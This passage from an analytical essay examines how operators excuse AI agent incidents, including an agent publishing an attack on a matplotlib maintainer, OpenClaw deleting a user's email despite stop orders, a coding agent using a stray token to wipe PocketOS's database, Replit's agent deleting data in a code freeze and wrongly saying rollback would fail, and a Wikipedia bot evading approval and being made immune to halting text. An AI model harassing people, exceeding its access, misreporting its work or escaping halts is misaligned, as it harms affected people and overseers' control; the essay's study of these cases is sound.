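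The account's GitHub activity is good evidence that software was running it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody sent the software a message in the eighth hour, because a private message from the operator would leave no trace on GitHub. An operator who wrote replies of five to ten words could have ordered the attack in one of them.

After reading the statement, Shambaugh put odds on three explanations.

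| What happened | Odds | Shambaugh's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run; long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them; a prose style and even apostrophes unlike the operator's; an apology and no further attacks, which does not fit a troll; little reason to expect the story to spread |
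| The operator ordered the post, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose statement nobody can verify; no activity logs beyond GitHub; the ability to message the agent throughout; six days of silence; the attention available to anyone with an apparently autonomous agent |
| A human wrote the post, or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook |

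He also listed profit as a possible motive. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within about two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, but he thought it was more likely created by opportunists with no connection to the operator.

The case against a purely human author is strong, but very little evidence shows whether the agent acted on its own or followed an order. The speed, style and invented details all suggest that a model wrote the text, but a model following an order would have written it in much the same way. Shambaugh counted it in the operator's favour that the persona file in their statement matched one in a later post by the agent, though both versions came from systems the operator controlled. He also thought that the attack post staying online suggested an absent operator, yet this operator admits discussing the backlash with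 the agent.

The rest is mostly a judgment about plausibility. The attack fits the persona file, and the operator had little obvious reason to want it. The agent also said in GitHub comments that its operator gave guidance only afterwards, but an agent's own explanations are poor evidence. Shambaugh had no motive to go easy on the operator, although his description of the case as the first of its kind depends on the agent having acted without orders. His 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it leaves a one in four chance that a human ordered, approved or wrote the attack.

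### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh thinks people care too much about which explanation is right, and he considers neither good news. If the operator ordered the attack, agents have made targeted harassment easy to produce and very hard to trace. If nobody ordered it, an agent attacked the person responsible for an obstacle it met. And if an agent can edit itself into this behaviour by chance, somebody could bring it about on purpose with little effort. He writes that the precise degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but does not change what the incident means for everyone else.

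This is largely correct for the target, since the post could have lost Shambaugh a job whoever was behind it. It is also correct for the policies he favours, which include making operators liable for their agents and requiring agents to be traceable to their operators. A rule that holds operators responsible whether or not they directed the act can be applied without establishing intent.

Whether the operator directed the act affects how much blame they deserve. Deliberately having a stranger defamed is worse than carelessly letting it happen, and most people would want an apology or penalty to reflect the difference. It also affects which preventive measures would work. Better ways of tracing and punishing people would help against operators who order attacks, but would do less about well-meaning operators who don't expect one. Those operators need safer defaults, models that don't respond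 to rejection with attacks, and a check before anything goes public. The number of future incidents may also depend on the answer, since ordered attacks are limited by how many people want to order them, while undirected attacks could come from anyone who runs an agent with a similar set-up.

Shambaugh presents the incident as a case study of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild", meaning that an AI system pursued ends its operator did not intend. If the operator asked for the attack, the agent did what its operator wanted, and the incident is evidence only that models will help with harassment. People who cite it as an example of an agent going wrong by itself are relying on the 75% figure.

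### Foreseeable without an order

This uncertainty lends little support to the operator's third and fourth claims. Even if the statement is entirely true, the configuration made something like the attack fairly likely.

An agent that sends unsolicited code to strangers will have some of it refused, and matplotlib already had a policy on AI contributions. The persona file's instructions to push back and call things out gave the agent a way to respond to refusal. The operator had also told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, which gave it a public place to respond. It was already using the blog this way, as *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), dated the day before the attack, describes the same pull request. The operator's habit of telling the agent to respond without asking removed the one point at which a person might have objected. No single setting called for an attack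 on a named individual, but together they made a hostile public post about a maintainer one of the more obvious ways for the agent to go wrong.

Some of this is hindsight. The agent's earlier post was harmless and even self-critical, describing how its "blind replacement" of code had broken a test build. Shambaugh knew of no previous attack like this one outside a laboratory. Anthropic had reported models threatening to expose an affair to avoid being shut down, but it had called its test scenarios contrived. So in February 2026 the operator could fairly say they had not expected the agent to research a man's life and speculate about his psychology. They had less excuse for not expecting it to be rude to someone in public, and that is enough to make the general kind of harm foreseeable. Anyone who has set up an agent in the same way since the case became widely known has less excuse than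 Rathbun's operator did.

The operator could have prevented the incident with little effort. An instruction in the persona file not to write about named people might have helped, though models can fail to follow such instructions. Withholding the blog's publishing credentials would have worked whatever the model wrote. The agent could then have saved its posts as drafts for the operator to release. The operator had set up the blog to read what the agent was doing, and reading a post before publication takes no longer than reading it afterwards.

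## "I told it to stop": claims that instructions were ignored

MJ Rathbun's operator never claimed to have forbidden the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Other operators have said that they gave their agent a clear order and it did the opposite. If true, this is a stronger excuse than not having directed the act, because it shows that the operator tried to prevent the harm. But it also makes it harder for the operator to say they did not foresee the harm, since someone who writes a rule against deleting data has evidently thought about an agent deleting data.

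### Requests and limits

An instruction to a language model is one part of the long text input that the model uses to generate its next output. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models usually do. But an instruction, even one typed in capitals, does not by itself prevent the model from running a command that violates it.

A permission takes effect after the model has produced a command. The system that holds the data checks the credentials sent with the command, then accepts or refuses it. This check is ordinary software, and its result doesn't depend on what the model has read or misunderstood. Suppose a man wants an agent to sort his email without deleting any. He can tell it not to delete anything, or he can give it a login that can label messages but not remove them. With the restricted login, the agent may label messages badly, but they will all still be there. He then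 has to delete the junk himself, and this kind of inconvenience is a large part of why people rely on instructions instead.

An operator can order an agent to stop through the model or through the software that runs it. If they type the order into a chat, it may only become more text for the model to read. If they press a stop button or shut down the program, the software ends the run regardless of what the model would have done. Some harnesses also scan the chat for particular words and end the run when they appear, so a person typing in a hurry may not know which kind of order they have given.

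Four questions help to test a claim that an agent ignored an instruction:

1. Did the operator give the instruction before the act, and did it cover the act?
2. Did it reach the agent while the agent was running?
3. Was it still in the agent's context (the text the model receives) when the agent acted?
4. Did anything outside the model enforce it?

An agent can only have ignored an instruction that was sent in time, reached it and was still in its context when it acted. Rathbun's operator told the agent to act more professionally only after the attack, so that message could not have prevented it. If a message was still in a queue, or had been left out when the context was summarized, the model could not have followed it, and the cause was the harness or where the operator put the instruction. An agent can ignore an instruction whether or not anything enforced it, but enforcement affects how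 much the claim excuses the operator.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

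The agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of messages. Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted of the conversation. She asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

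Yue had given two kinds of instruction, one before the deletions and three during them, and they probably failed for different reasons.

#### How compaction can lose an instruction

Yue blamed context compaction for the loss of her original instruction. Each batch of emails an agent retrieves takes up part of its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), a copy of the documentation from around that time, the harness summarizes the older part of the conversation as the window fills. On its next turn, the model receives that summary in place of the older messages, along with the recent messages word for word.

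An instruction typed at the start of a long job is among the oldest text, so it survives compaction only if the summary includes it. "The user wants old email sorted and archived" would be a fair summary of Yue's session, but it omits her crucial order to wait. Her agent was also doing a legitimate archiving job in other accounts, so without that order it could have mistaken the new inbox for part of the same clean-up. Another of its commands spared anything on a "keep list", which suggests that the agent still had the results of its sorting.

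This explanation is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rightly attributes it to Yue. The best evidence for it is that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox and failed on a large one. However, The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent told her afterwards, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". That reply is weak evidence against the explanation, because her question had just restated the instruction.

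When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find but might have missed one. OpenClaw saves each compaction summary in the session's transcript, so someone with access to hers could check whether the summary included the order to wait.

The current version of OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes more protection for the user's messages. When a history is too long to summarise in full, the harness reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages, because these contain requests and corrections. It also keeps a copy of the active request through repeated compactions. According to the documentation, older details and pending requests can still drop out when the summary runs short of space.

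#### What happened to the stop messages

The agent probably carried on after 6:01 because the model did not receive Yue's orders to stop in time. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January, states that by default a message sent during a run waited until the run ended. Compaction does not explain the agent's behavior, since the orders were then the newest messages in the chat.

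As an exception for emergencies, the harness would abort a run at once if the user sent "/stop" or one of six single words, including "stop" and "abort". But the word had to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" did not count. If Yue's copy worked in the standard way, sending only "stop" would have aborted the run.

OpenClaw's developers expanded the list of stop phrases almost immediately. Their code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", though its automated tests still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message. The release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post, list that phrase as an addition too. The notes (OpenClaw, 2026) give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message the harness would now catch. Neither document mentions Yue, but the new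 list contained all three of her orders word for word, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Yue's OpenClaw version and settings are not public, so it remains an inference that her order to stop was stuck in a queue. That is still a better explanation than the one in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in which the agent "ignored her commands". The difference matters for deciding what to fix. A model that disregards a clear order needs different training, but better training won't help if a fault in the harness leaves the order in a queue.

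OpenClaw later changed the queue too. According to Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a summary of the 29 April release, new messages now go to the running agent by default. OpenClaw's current *Command queue* specifies that the model sees them after any command already under way has finished and before its next decision. An agent that has started one long deletion command will therefore complete it before the model reads an instruction to stop.

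#### An explanation without an excuse

When asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, Yue said it was a mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she "got overconfident" after the weeks of success. This is not an excuse in Scott and Lyman's sense, because she did not deny responsibility. She said that the agent had acted against her instruction and that she had been wrong to trust it, and both can be true.

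She could be candid more easily than most operators could, because the email was her own and she owed nobody else an apology. But she had a good case against OpenClaw and did not press it.

She was right about the overconfidence. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so weeks of success with one wouldn't show what happens when the window fills. She could have put the instruction to wait in one of OpenClaw's standing files, which the harness sends to the model on every turn. The agent said afterwards that it had saved the requirement to its memory as a "hard rule". This might protect the rule from the next compaction, but the agent could still disregard it.

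### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane stressed that the model was not one of Cursor's cheaper options, since he expected vendors to say he should have used a better one.

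The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to match. It searched for another and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to order Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took a single command and about nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept them inside the same volume.

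PocketOS already had written safety rules, though whether they covered the act is slightly less clear. Their wording is public only because the agent quoted some of them in a written confession. Crane confirmed that the quotations were consistent with his project's rules and Cursor's published ones. The most relevant rule forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. Still, anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have seen that it applied, and another rule forbade guessing.

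The rules were probably in the agent's context, because they were standing instructions rather than a remark made early in a long chat. The agent could also quote them when asked, although it might have reread them by then. Nobody ordered the agent to stop, and nine seconds would have been too short for that. On the available evidence, Crane's complaint is closer than Yue's to a true case of an agent acting against an instruction it had.

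But nothing enforced the rules. The token worked, so Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real barriers have to be in the token system and in the software that handles deletions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) likewise observes that the agent broke its written rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". "Handed" is slightly unfair to PocketOS, which never meant to give the agent this token. But an agent that can search a computer's files can use any working credential it finds there, so in practice its access includes whatever those credentials allow.

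#### What Railway replied

Crane reports that he notified Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Abdelwahab later wrote on Railway's blog that the API had always run valid commands as soon as they arrived, because automated scripts depended on that, though Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

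Railway's staff already knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that this was in Railway's published documentation. Cooper may have meant that such a deletion should not be possible, but the API did allow it.

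Crane also complains that nothing warned him the token, which he had created to manage web domains, could delete data. A page about what the delete command does does not answer this complaint, because a customer can read it without learning that a token made for another purpose can issue the command.

Railway recovered the database, so the three-month gap Crane described in the records was not permanent. It also changed the API to hold deleted volumes for 48 hours. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company explained that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer wipe data with one command. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's post as an apparent admission of some fault, which seems right.

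Crane is less forthcoming about PocketOS in his post. He called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", but did not list PocketOS, although his company had left a powerful token where a test agent could read it and its only other backup was three months old. As a customer of Railway and Cursor, Crane had strong grounds for complaint. But he was the supplier to the rental businesses that could not find their Saturday bookings. They had chosen neither Railway nor Cursor, so "we gave it explicit safety rules" is only a partial excuse to them.

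### Replit and the code freeze

In an earlier case, the operator could give the agent instructions, but the platform offered no way to enforce them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent several days building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to always show all proposed changes before making them.

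By Lemkin's account, both instructions came before the deletion and clearly covered it. It is unknown whether they were still in the agent's context after days of work. The agent wrote a confession that it had disregarded his directives, but it could have written that whether or not they were still in its context.

The lack of enforcement is much better documented. Engineers can enforce a code freeze by setting their tools to reject changes, but Lemkin had only told the agent not to make any. SaaStr, his company's site, noted that Replit then had no planning-only mode, so users could not discuss an idea with the agent without risking changes to live code. The agent developing the application could also alter the database that real users depended on.

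Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the complaint. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", promised Lemkin a refund and announced an inquiry into the cause. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Fortune (2025) lists other changes, including a planning-only mode and better rollback, which restores an earlier state. Masad also acknowledged the "code freeze" problem, and Tom's Hardware took this to mean that a freeze would hold in future.

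Most of these changes replace a request to the agent with a limit on what it can do. Once the databases are separate, an agent working on the development copy cannot damage the live one by forgetting or disregarding a freeze. Masad treated the complaint as evidence that his product lacked something, and on these facts he was right to do so rather than say, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the customer should have configured things better.

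The loss was also less severe than Lemkin first believed. The agent had told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

Typing an order to stop and pressing the Stop button still have different effects on Replit. According to Replit's current *Message Queue* documentation, the agent handles queued messages after it finishes its current turn, unless the user moves one into that turn. The Stop button interrupts the work.

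### When it is reasonable to rely on an instruction

Lemkin asked how anybody could use such a tool for live systems "if it ignores all orders". The question is fair, because people buy agents to follow instructions in plain language, and it would be odd to call a customer careless for believing that they do. Fortune (2026) notes that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website began "Clears your inbox". Compaction took a director of alignment at Meta by surprise, and most people who read that sentence will know far less about it than she does.

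What exactly a maker promises matters, though. In its slogan, OpenClaw says what the agent can do but does not promise that it will wait for approval. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, went further and described a limit, "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might "alter or destroy production environments". The agent at PocketOS issued just such a command. If the guardrails were switched on, Crane had good reason to rely on them and Cursor has a lot to explain. He does not say in his post whether they were on, and he quotes no reply from Cursor about the incident.

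Crane also cites an earlier failure in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. In December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in the mode. This strengthens Crane's case against Cursor, but it would weaken his defence of his own choices if he knew about it before April. He may have found it only while writing his post.

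How far to trust an instruction also depends on what happens when it fails. An agent that follows a rule 99 times out of 100 is good enough if the rule is about formatting reports, because someone can fix the hundredth report. But if the rule protects a company's only recent copy of its bookings, and the agent has a chance to break it every working day, the company should expect to lose the bookings within a few months. The loss would feel like a surprise because the agent had followed the rule until then.

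Having given an instruction is therefore a weaker excuse for an operator who could easily have set a limit. Yue wanted only suggestions for the inbox she added, so read-only access would have been enough. Crane could have kept the token off any machine where an agent ran, though he would have been more likely to do so if Railway had told him what the token could delete. Lemkin seems to have had no comparable setting to change. He could still have kept real data off the platform, but a company that sells an agent for building working applications can hardly blame a customer for using it to build one.

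## "It was right on the merits": defending what the agent produced

Yue, Crane and Lemkin all agreed that their agents had done something wrong. Some operators don't concede this and reply that the agent's work was accurate or useful, and that critics should have looked at the work instead of asking where it came from. In Scott and Lyman's terms, this is a justification, so the operator doesn't need to show that the agent acted alone or disobeyed anyone.

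When somebody complains that an agent had no business editing their website, an operator who answers that the edits were good hasn't addressed the complaint. The answer treats three separate questions as one: whether the output was correct, whether the agent was allowed to produce it there, and whether its later conduct was acceptable. A man who repairs a stranger's garden wall without asking may do excellent work and still be trespassing. If the owner objects and he puts leaflets about her ingratitude through every door in the street, the quality of his repair doesn't excuse that either.

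### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude began editing the English Wikipedia under the account name TomWikiAssist. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent wrote new articles on Long Bets (a site for wagers about the distant future), Constitutional AI (a way of training models on written principles) and Scalable Oversight (research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors).

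IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that volunteers at first accepted some of the agent's changes. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of a language model on 6 March. The agent then disclosed what it was and added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. One editor posted text designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

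Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. Within a week Chaotic Enby returned to the agent's talk page to ask what it had been for, and it answered at length, naming its alleged operator. An editor tried the halting text again, this time without effect. The agent responded with a conduct complaint, accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for trying to halt it, and of a personal attack for asking who ran it. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. Wikipedia then took away its access to the talk page.

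The agent continued posting on Moltbook and on a blog signed "tom". In *The Interrogation*, tom (2026) called the block "Fair" but wrote that the editors had barely mentioned the edits and had asked about the agent and its operator instead. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* brought the affair to a wider audience at the end of March.

Jacobs told 404 Media that the ban was an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he had thought the bot "could probably do a decent job" of adding it. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports a milder view, that he understood the wish to block the agent but thought the editors went too far by trying to manipulate it and identify him. He also gave an interview to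 Nieman Lab, whose *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised at how upset people got and as calling them "disoriented and terrified".

### How good the articles were

Jacobs was in a poor position to vouch for the articles. ForkLog reports that after the first few he let the agent work alone and stopped following it closely, and that some of what it wrote struck him as strange. According to the agent's blog, he did not review the edits before they went live. Any claim he makes for their quality therefore rests largely on the agent's own reports.

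According to tom, in *Being Flagged*, the agent looked up each cited paper in public databases and compared its factual claims with the sources. It denied inventing references, but admitted to wrong years, citation templates filled in badly, and doubtful judgments about which subjects deserve an article. When an editor pointed out citation errors in the Constitutional AI article, the agent fixed them the same day.

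The Wikipedian, which had no sympathy for the agent, called the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one. Editors have since replaced it with a redirect. Barrientos calls the articles well sourced in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* but does not say who checked them. On this evidence, the articles were probably decent but had some mistakes, which is a weaker claim than the blog's "cited and accurate".

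Looking a paper up in a database shows only that the paper exists. Somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and language models are prone to citing papers for claims the papers don't support. Wikipedia also requires articles to be neutral. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI and uses it to train Claude, so an agent running on Claude was describing a method used to train its own model. The article may have been balanced, but a reviewer would have had good reason to check.

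### Whether the agent was allowed to write them

Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless, useful and approved, so a bot that makes flawless edits without approval still violates it. Editors did not invent the approval requirement for language models. In a discussion on Wikipedia (2024), two years before Jacobs's agent appeared, an editor called an account running a bot without approval "an easy case" for a block.

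The agent's own explanation makes the breach look less innocent. According to *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (tom, 2026), it knew that a bot account needed approval, so it used an ordinary user account, reasoning that the rule did not apply there. But the policy covers all automated editing and requires bots to have separate accounts. In the post, the agent admits that its reading was convenient because approval was slow, and concludes, "Arriving at the right destination through bad navigation is still bad navigation." Whoever or whatever prompted that sentence, it is a good answer to the merits argument, although it assumes that what the agent produced was right.

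Wikipedia also had an existing rule against using AI to write new articles from scratch. Its broader guideline against AI-generated article text dates from 20 March, two weeks after volunteers flagged the account, so it cannot have been the reason for the block. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that editors approved the guideline by 40 votes to 2 and that the agent did not prompt their decision.

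Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, which reviews bots for technical soundness and quality, was a proper place for Jacobs to argue that the agent's edits were good. He could have asked it to look at a sample before the agent published anything. He didn't, so volunteers had to discover the agent and assess it afterwards.

### Complaints, code changes and blog posts

Some of the agent's complaints had substance. "Clanker" is rude, and Wikipedia has strict rules against exposing a user's identity. By the agent's account, one editor asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn profiles and then emailed to ask, "Is this Bryan?" Still, somebody has to answer for an automated account, and asking who runs it is not an attack on that person. The agent even concedes on its blog that wanting a human to hold responsible is reasonable.

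The editor the agent had accused searched its public code history to find out why the second attempt to halt it had failed. The Wikipedian reports that he found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. That would explain the failure, but the timing alone does not show the reason for the change.

There is a good reason for such a change, since a careful operator will want an agent to ignore planted instructions like the ones in Chen and colleagues' example. But the editors were dealing with an agent whose operator was not watching it closely, and the text had been one of their few ways to stop it. An operator who removes that option ought to give the people affected another, such as an address where somebody will answer. It would have been simpler to switch the agent off once Wikipedia had blocked it.

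Jacobs also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. The admission is vague, but if he did suggest it, the protest was partly his own, even if he didn't dictate the complaint. Readers saw it as the agent's grievance about being banned, when it may have begun as a request from Jacobs, who thought the ban was unfair and could have argued that under his own name.

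### The matplotlib pull request

In the matplotlib dispute, the agent, MJ Rathbun, defended its own code on the merits, and much more aggressively. Briefly's *An AI agent just tried to shame a software engineer* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had closed its pull request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." Willison recorded that the agent added in the discussion thread, "Judge the code, not the coder."

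The code probably did run faster. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* gives the gain as roughly 36%. That figure came from the issue in which matplotlib had already described the task. In one benchmark there, the existing function took 20.63 microseconds and the replacement took 13.18, which is 36% less time. In another, the saving was 24%. Both savings were less than nine microseconds per call, so a program would have to call the function more than a thousand times to save a hundredth of a second.

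The substitution is also safe only for some shapes of data. Rathbun recorded that the agent cut its replacements from 52 in 20 files to 9 in 4 files before the automated checks passed. Its post called mechanical replacements "dangerous", which is a fair argument for matplotlib's rule that a human who understands the change must vouch for it.

Matplotlib had labelled the task a "Good first issue", which open-source projects use for easy jobs that let newcomers learn how to contribute. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explained that writing up the issue and measuring the gain had taken him longer than making the change himself would have, and that this effort is wasted on an agent. He added that the maintainers had since decided the gain varied too much between machines to be worth pursuing, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

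"Judge the code, not the coder" is a decent principle for most open-source work, where maintainers routinely accept improvements from strangers using pseudonyms. It fits badly here because the project had set the task for the coder's benefit. Even if Shambaugh had been wrong, the agent would have had grounds to appeal to the other maintainers, but not to publish an attack on him.

### What good work can justify

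The quality of an agent's work should affect how editors handle it. If an unapproved agent has written an accurate article, deleting the article may only make the encyclopedia worse, and editors can keep the text while blocking the account. If the agent has invented its sources, editors need to remove the article and check everything else the agent edited. Good work is also a reason for leniency towards an operator who applies for approval later.

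The accuracy of an agent's edits also matters to whether a rule is wise. Wikipedia's new guideline is based on the observation that text from language models "often violates" its core policies. That leaves room for text that complies, and a long record of accurate edits by agents would weaken the case for a general ban. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions editors have already made: people may use a model to copy-edit their own writing or to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

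A strict rule can also discourage honesty, because an operator who expects to be blocked after disclosing an agent has a reason to keep quiet. Chaotic Enby, whose real name is Ilyas Lebleu, said editors "got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open". On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had been editing a range of articles and ignoring warnings. A usable approval process would give careful operators an incentive to come forward.

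The argument from merit is older than language models. *Critical Point of View*, a collection of essays on Wikipedia edited by Geert Lovink and Nathaniel Tkacz, describes a 2006 episode in which an operator defended his bot's nomination, partly in jest, by pointing out that it had made more than a thousand edits. The slogan was "Bots are editors too!" A thousand good edits are a fine reason to let a bot keep making that kind of edit, but they don't show that it should have a say in how the site is run.

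Good work can't make permission unnecessary either, because somebody has to check that it is good. An agent can write an article in minutes, while a volunteer may need an afternoon to read its sources. Even harmless messages take up people's time. In December 2025, agents run by a project called AI Village sent prominent programmers unsolicited "acts of kindness", which Willison described as time-wasting spam. A rule about who may contribute lets a community decide how much checking to take on. If Wikipedia exempted every agent whose work was good, it would have to admit all agents until volunteers had checked their work, since the operator of a bad agent will usually say that its work is good too.

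## Using the agent's own apology or explanation as testimony

Jacobs had not reviewed his agent's Wikipedia edits, so he relied largely on what the agent had written about its own work to defend them. Other operators ask their agent what happened and post its answer as evidence, and reporters then quote it much as they would quote a witness.

### What the agents wrote

The title of Crane's post about PocketOS ends with "It Confessed in Writing". Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* quotes the agent's confession under the headline, where a rule against guessing, which contains an expletive, is followed by "and that's exactly what I did". After somebody copied Crane's post to a FreeBSD forum, one reader objected that you might as well say "my tarot deck confessed to me".

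After the Replit deletion, Lemkin posted his chat with the agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent had apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quoted more of the text, including the agent's statement that it had "panicked".

Reporters also accused this agent of lying. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) has "told fibs galore" in its headline, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it did before it "admitted" it. A source that makes things up is still unreliable when it confesses. People believe human confessions partly because confessing usually harms the speaker. An agent has no job to lose, so less deters it from confessing to something it didn't do.

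MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib dispute, defended its operator in a comment that The Shamblog reproduces. It argued that "the operator is responsible" confuses two relationships, because a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But the operator could also have switched the agent off. The agent added that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack, and that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards "bears less responsibility" than one who urges restraint beforehand. This is backwards, since warning an employee in advance usually reduces a boss's blame. Shambaugh called the comment confused, noting that the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and advised against relying on it much.

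The Wikipedia agent, tom, gave a more measured statement. Chaotic Enby had asked whether Bryan instructed it to edit Wikipedia or whether it took "that decision on your own". Tom attributed part of the decision to each of them, writing that "Bryan set a general direction; the specific articles were my choices". The agent had also said that it edited the articles because it found the topics interesting, but Jacobs had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, so it may only have been repeating his instruction. In the same post, the agent wrote that the text meant to halt it "doesn't affect my responses", although The Wikipedian reported that the first attempt had stopped it.

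Reporters made a similar mistake with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posts its replies publicly on X. In late December 2025 Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls, and Newsweek, among others, reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Because Grok wrote both on request, reporters had no good reason to quote the apology as the company's position and leave out the non-apology. When Reuters contacted xAI, the company sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* in the newsletter The Present Age.

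### How a model produces an explanation

When someone asks an agent about something it did, the question is added to whatever remains of the transcript, and the model generates an answer that fits the whole text. It has no stored motive to look up. The model can accurately describe the deletion command and the rule against it if both are still in the transcript, but it may fill any gap left by compaction with something plausible.

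An agent's explanation may come from a different model than the one that acted. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so one model may have written the attack and another the explanation.

An agent's answer also depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes telling ChatGPT that it had urged a company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised, though it had never given this advice.

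The word "panicked" in the Replit agent's confession may not explain the deletion. A log can show which command ran and when, but it can't confirm that the agent panicked. People who destroy something by mistake often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing is likely to use the word in an apology, whatever the actual cause.

People also invent reasons for their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people gave plausible but mistaken reasons for preferring one item to another. Agents' explanations seem less strange in light of this, but they are no more trustworthy.

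### Experiments on stated reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a testable version of this definition, in which the tester changes one thing in the input and checks whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the change if, and only if, it altered the decision.

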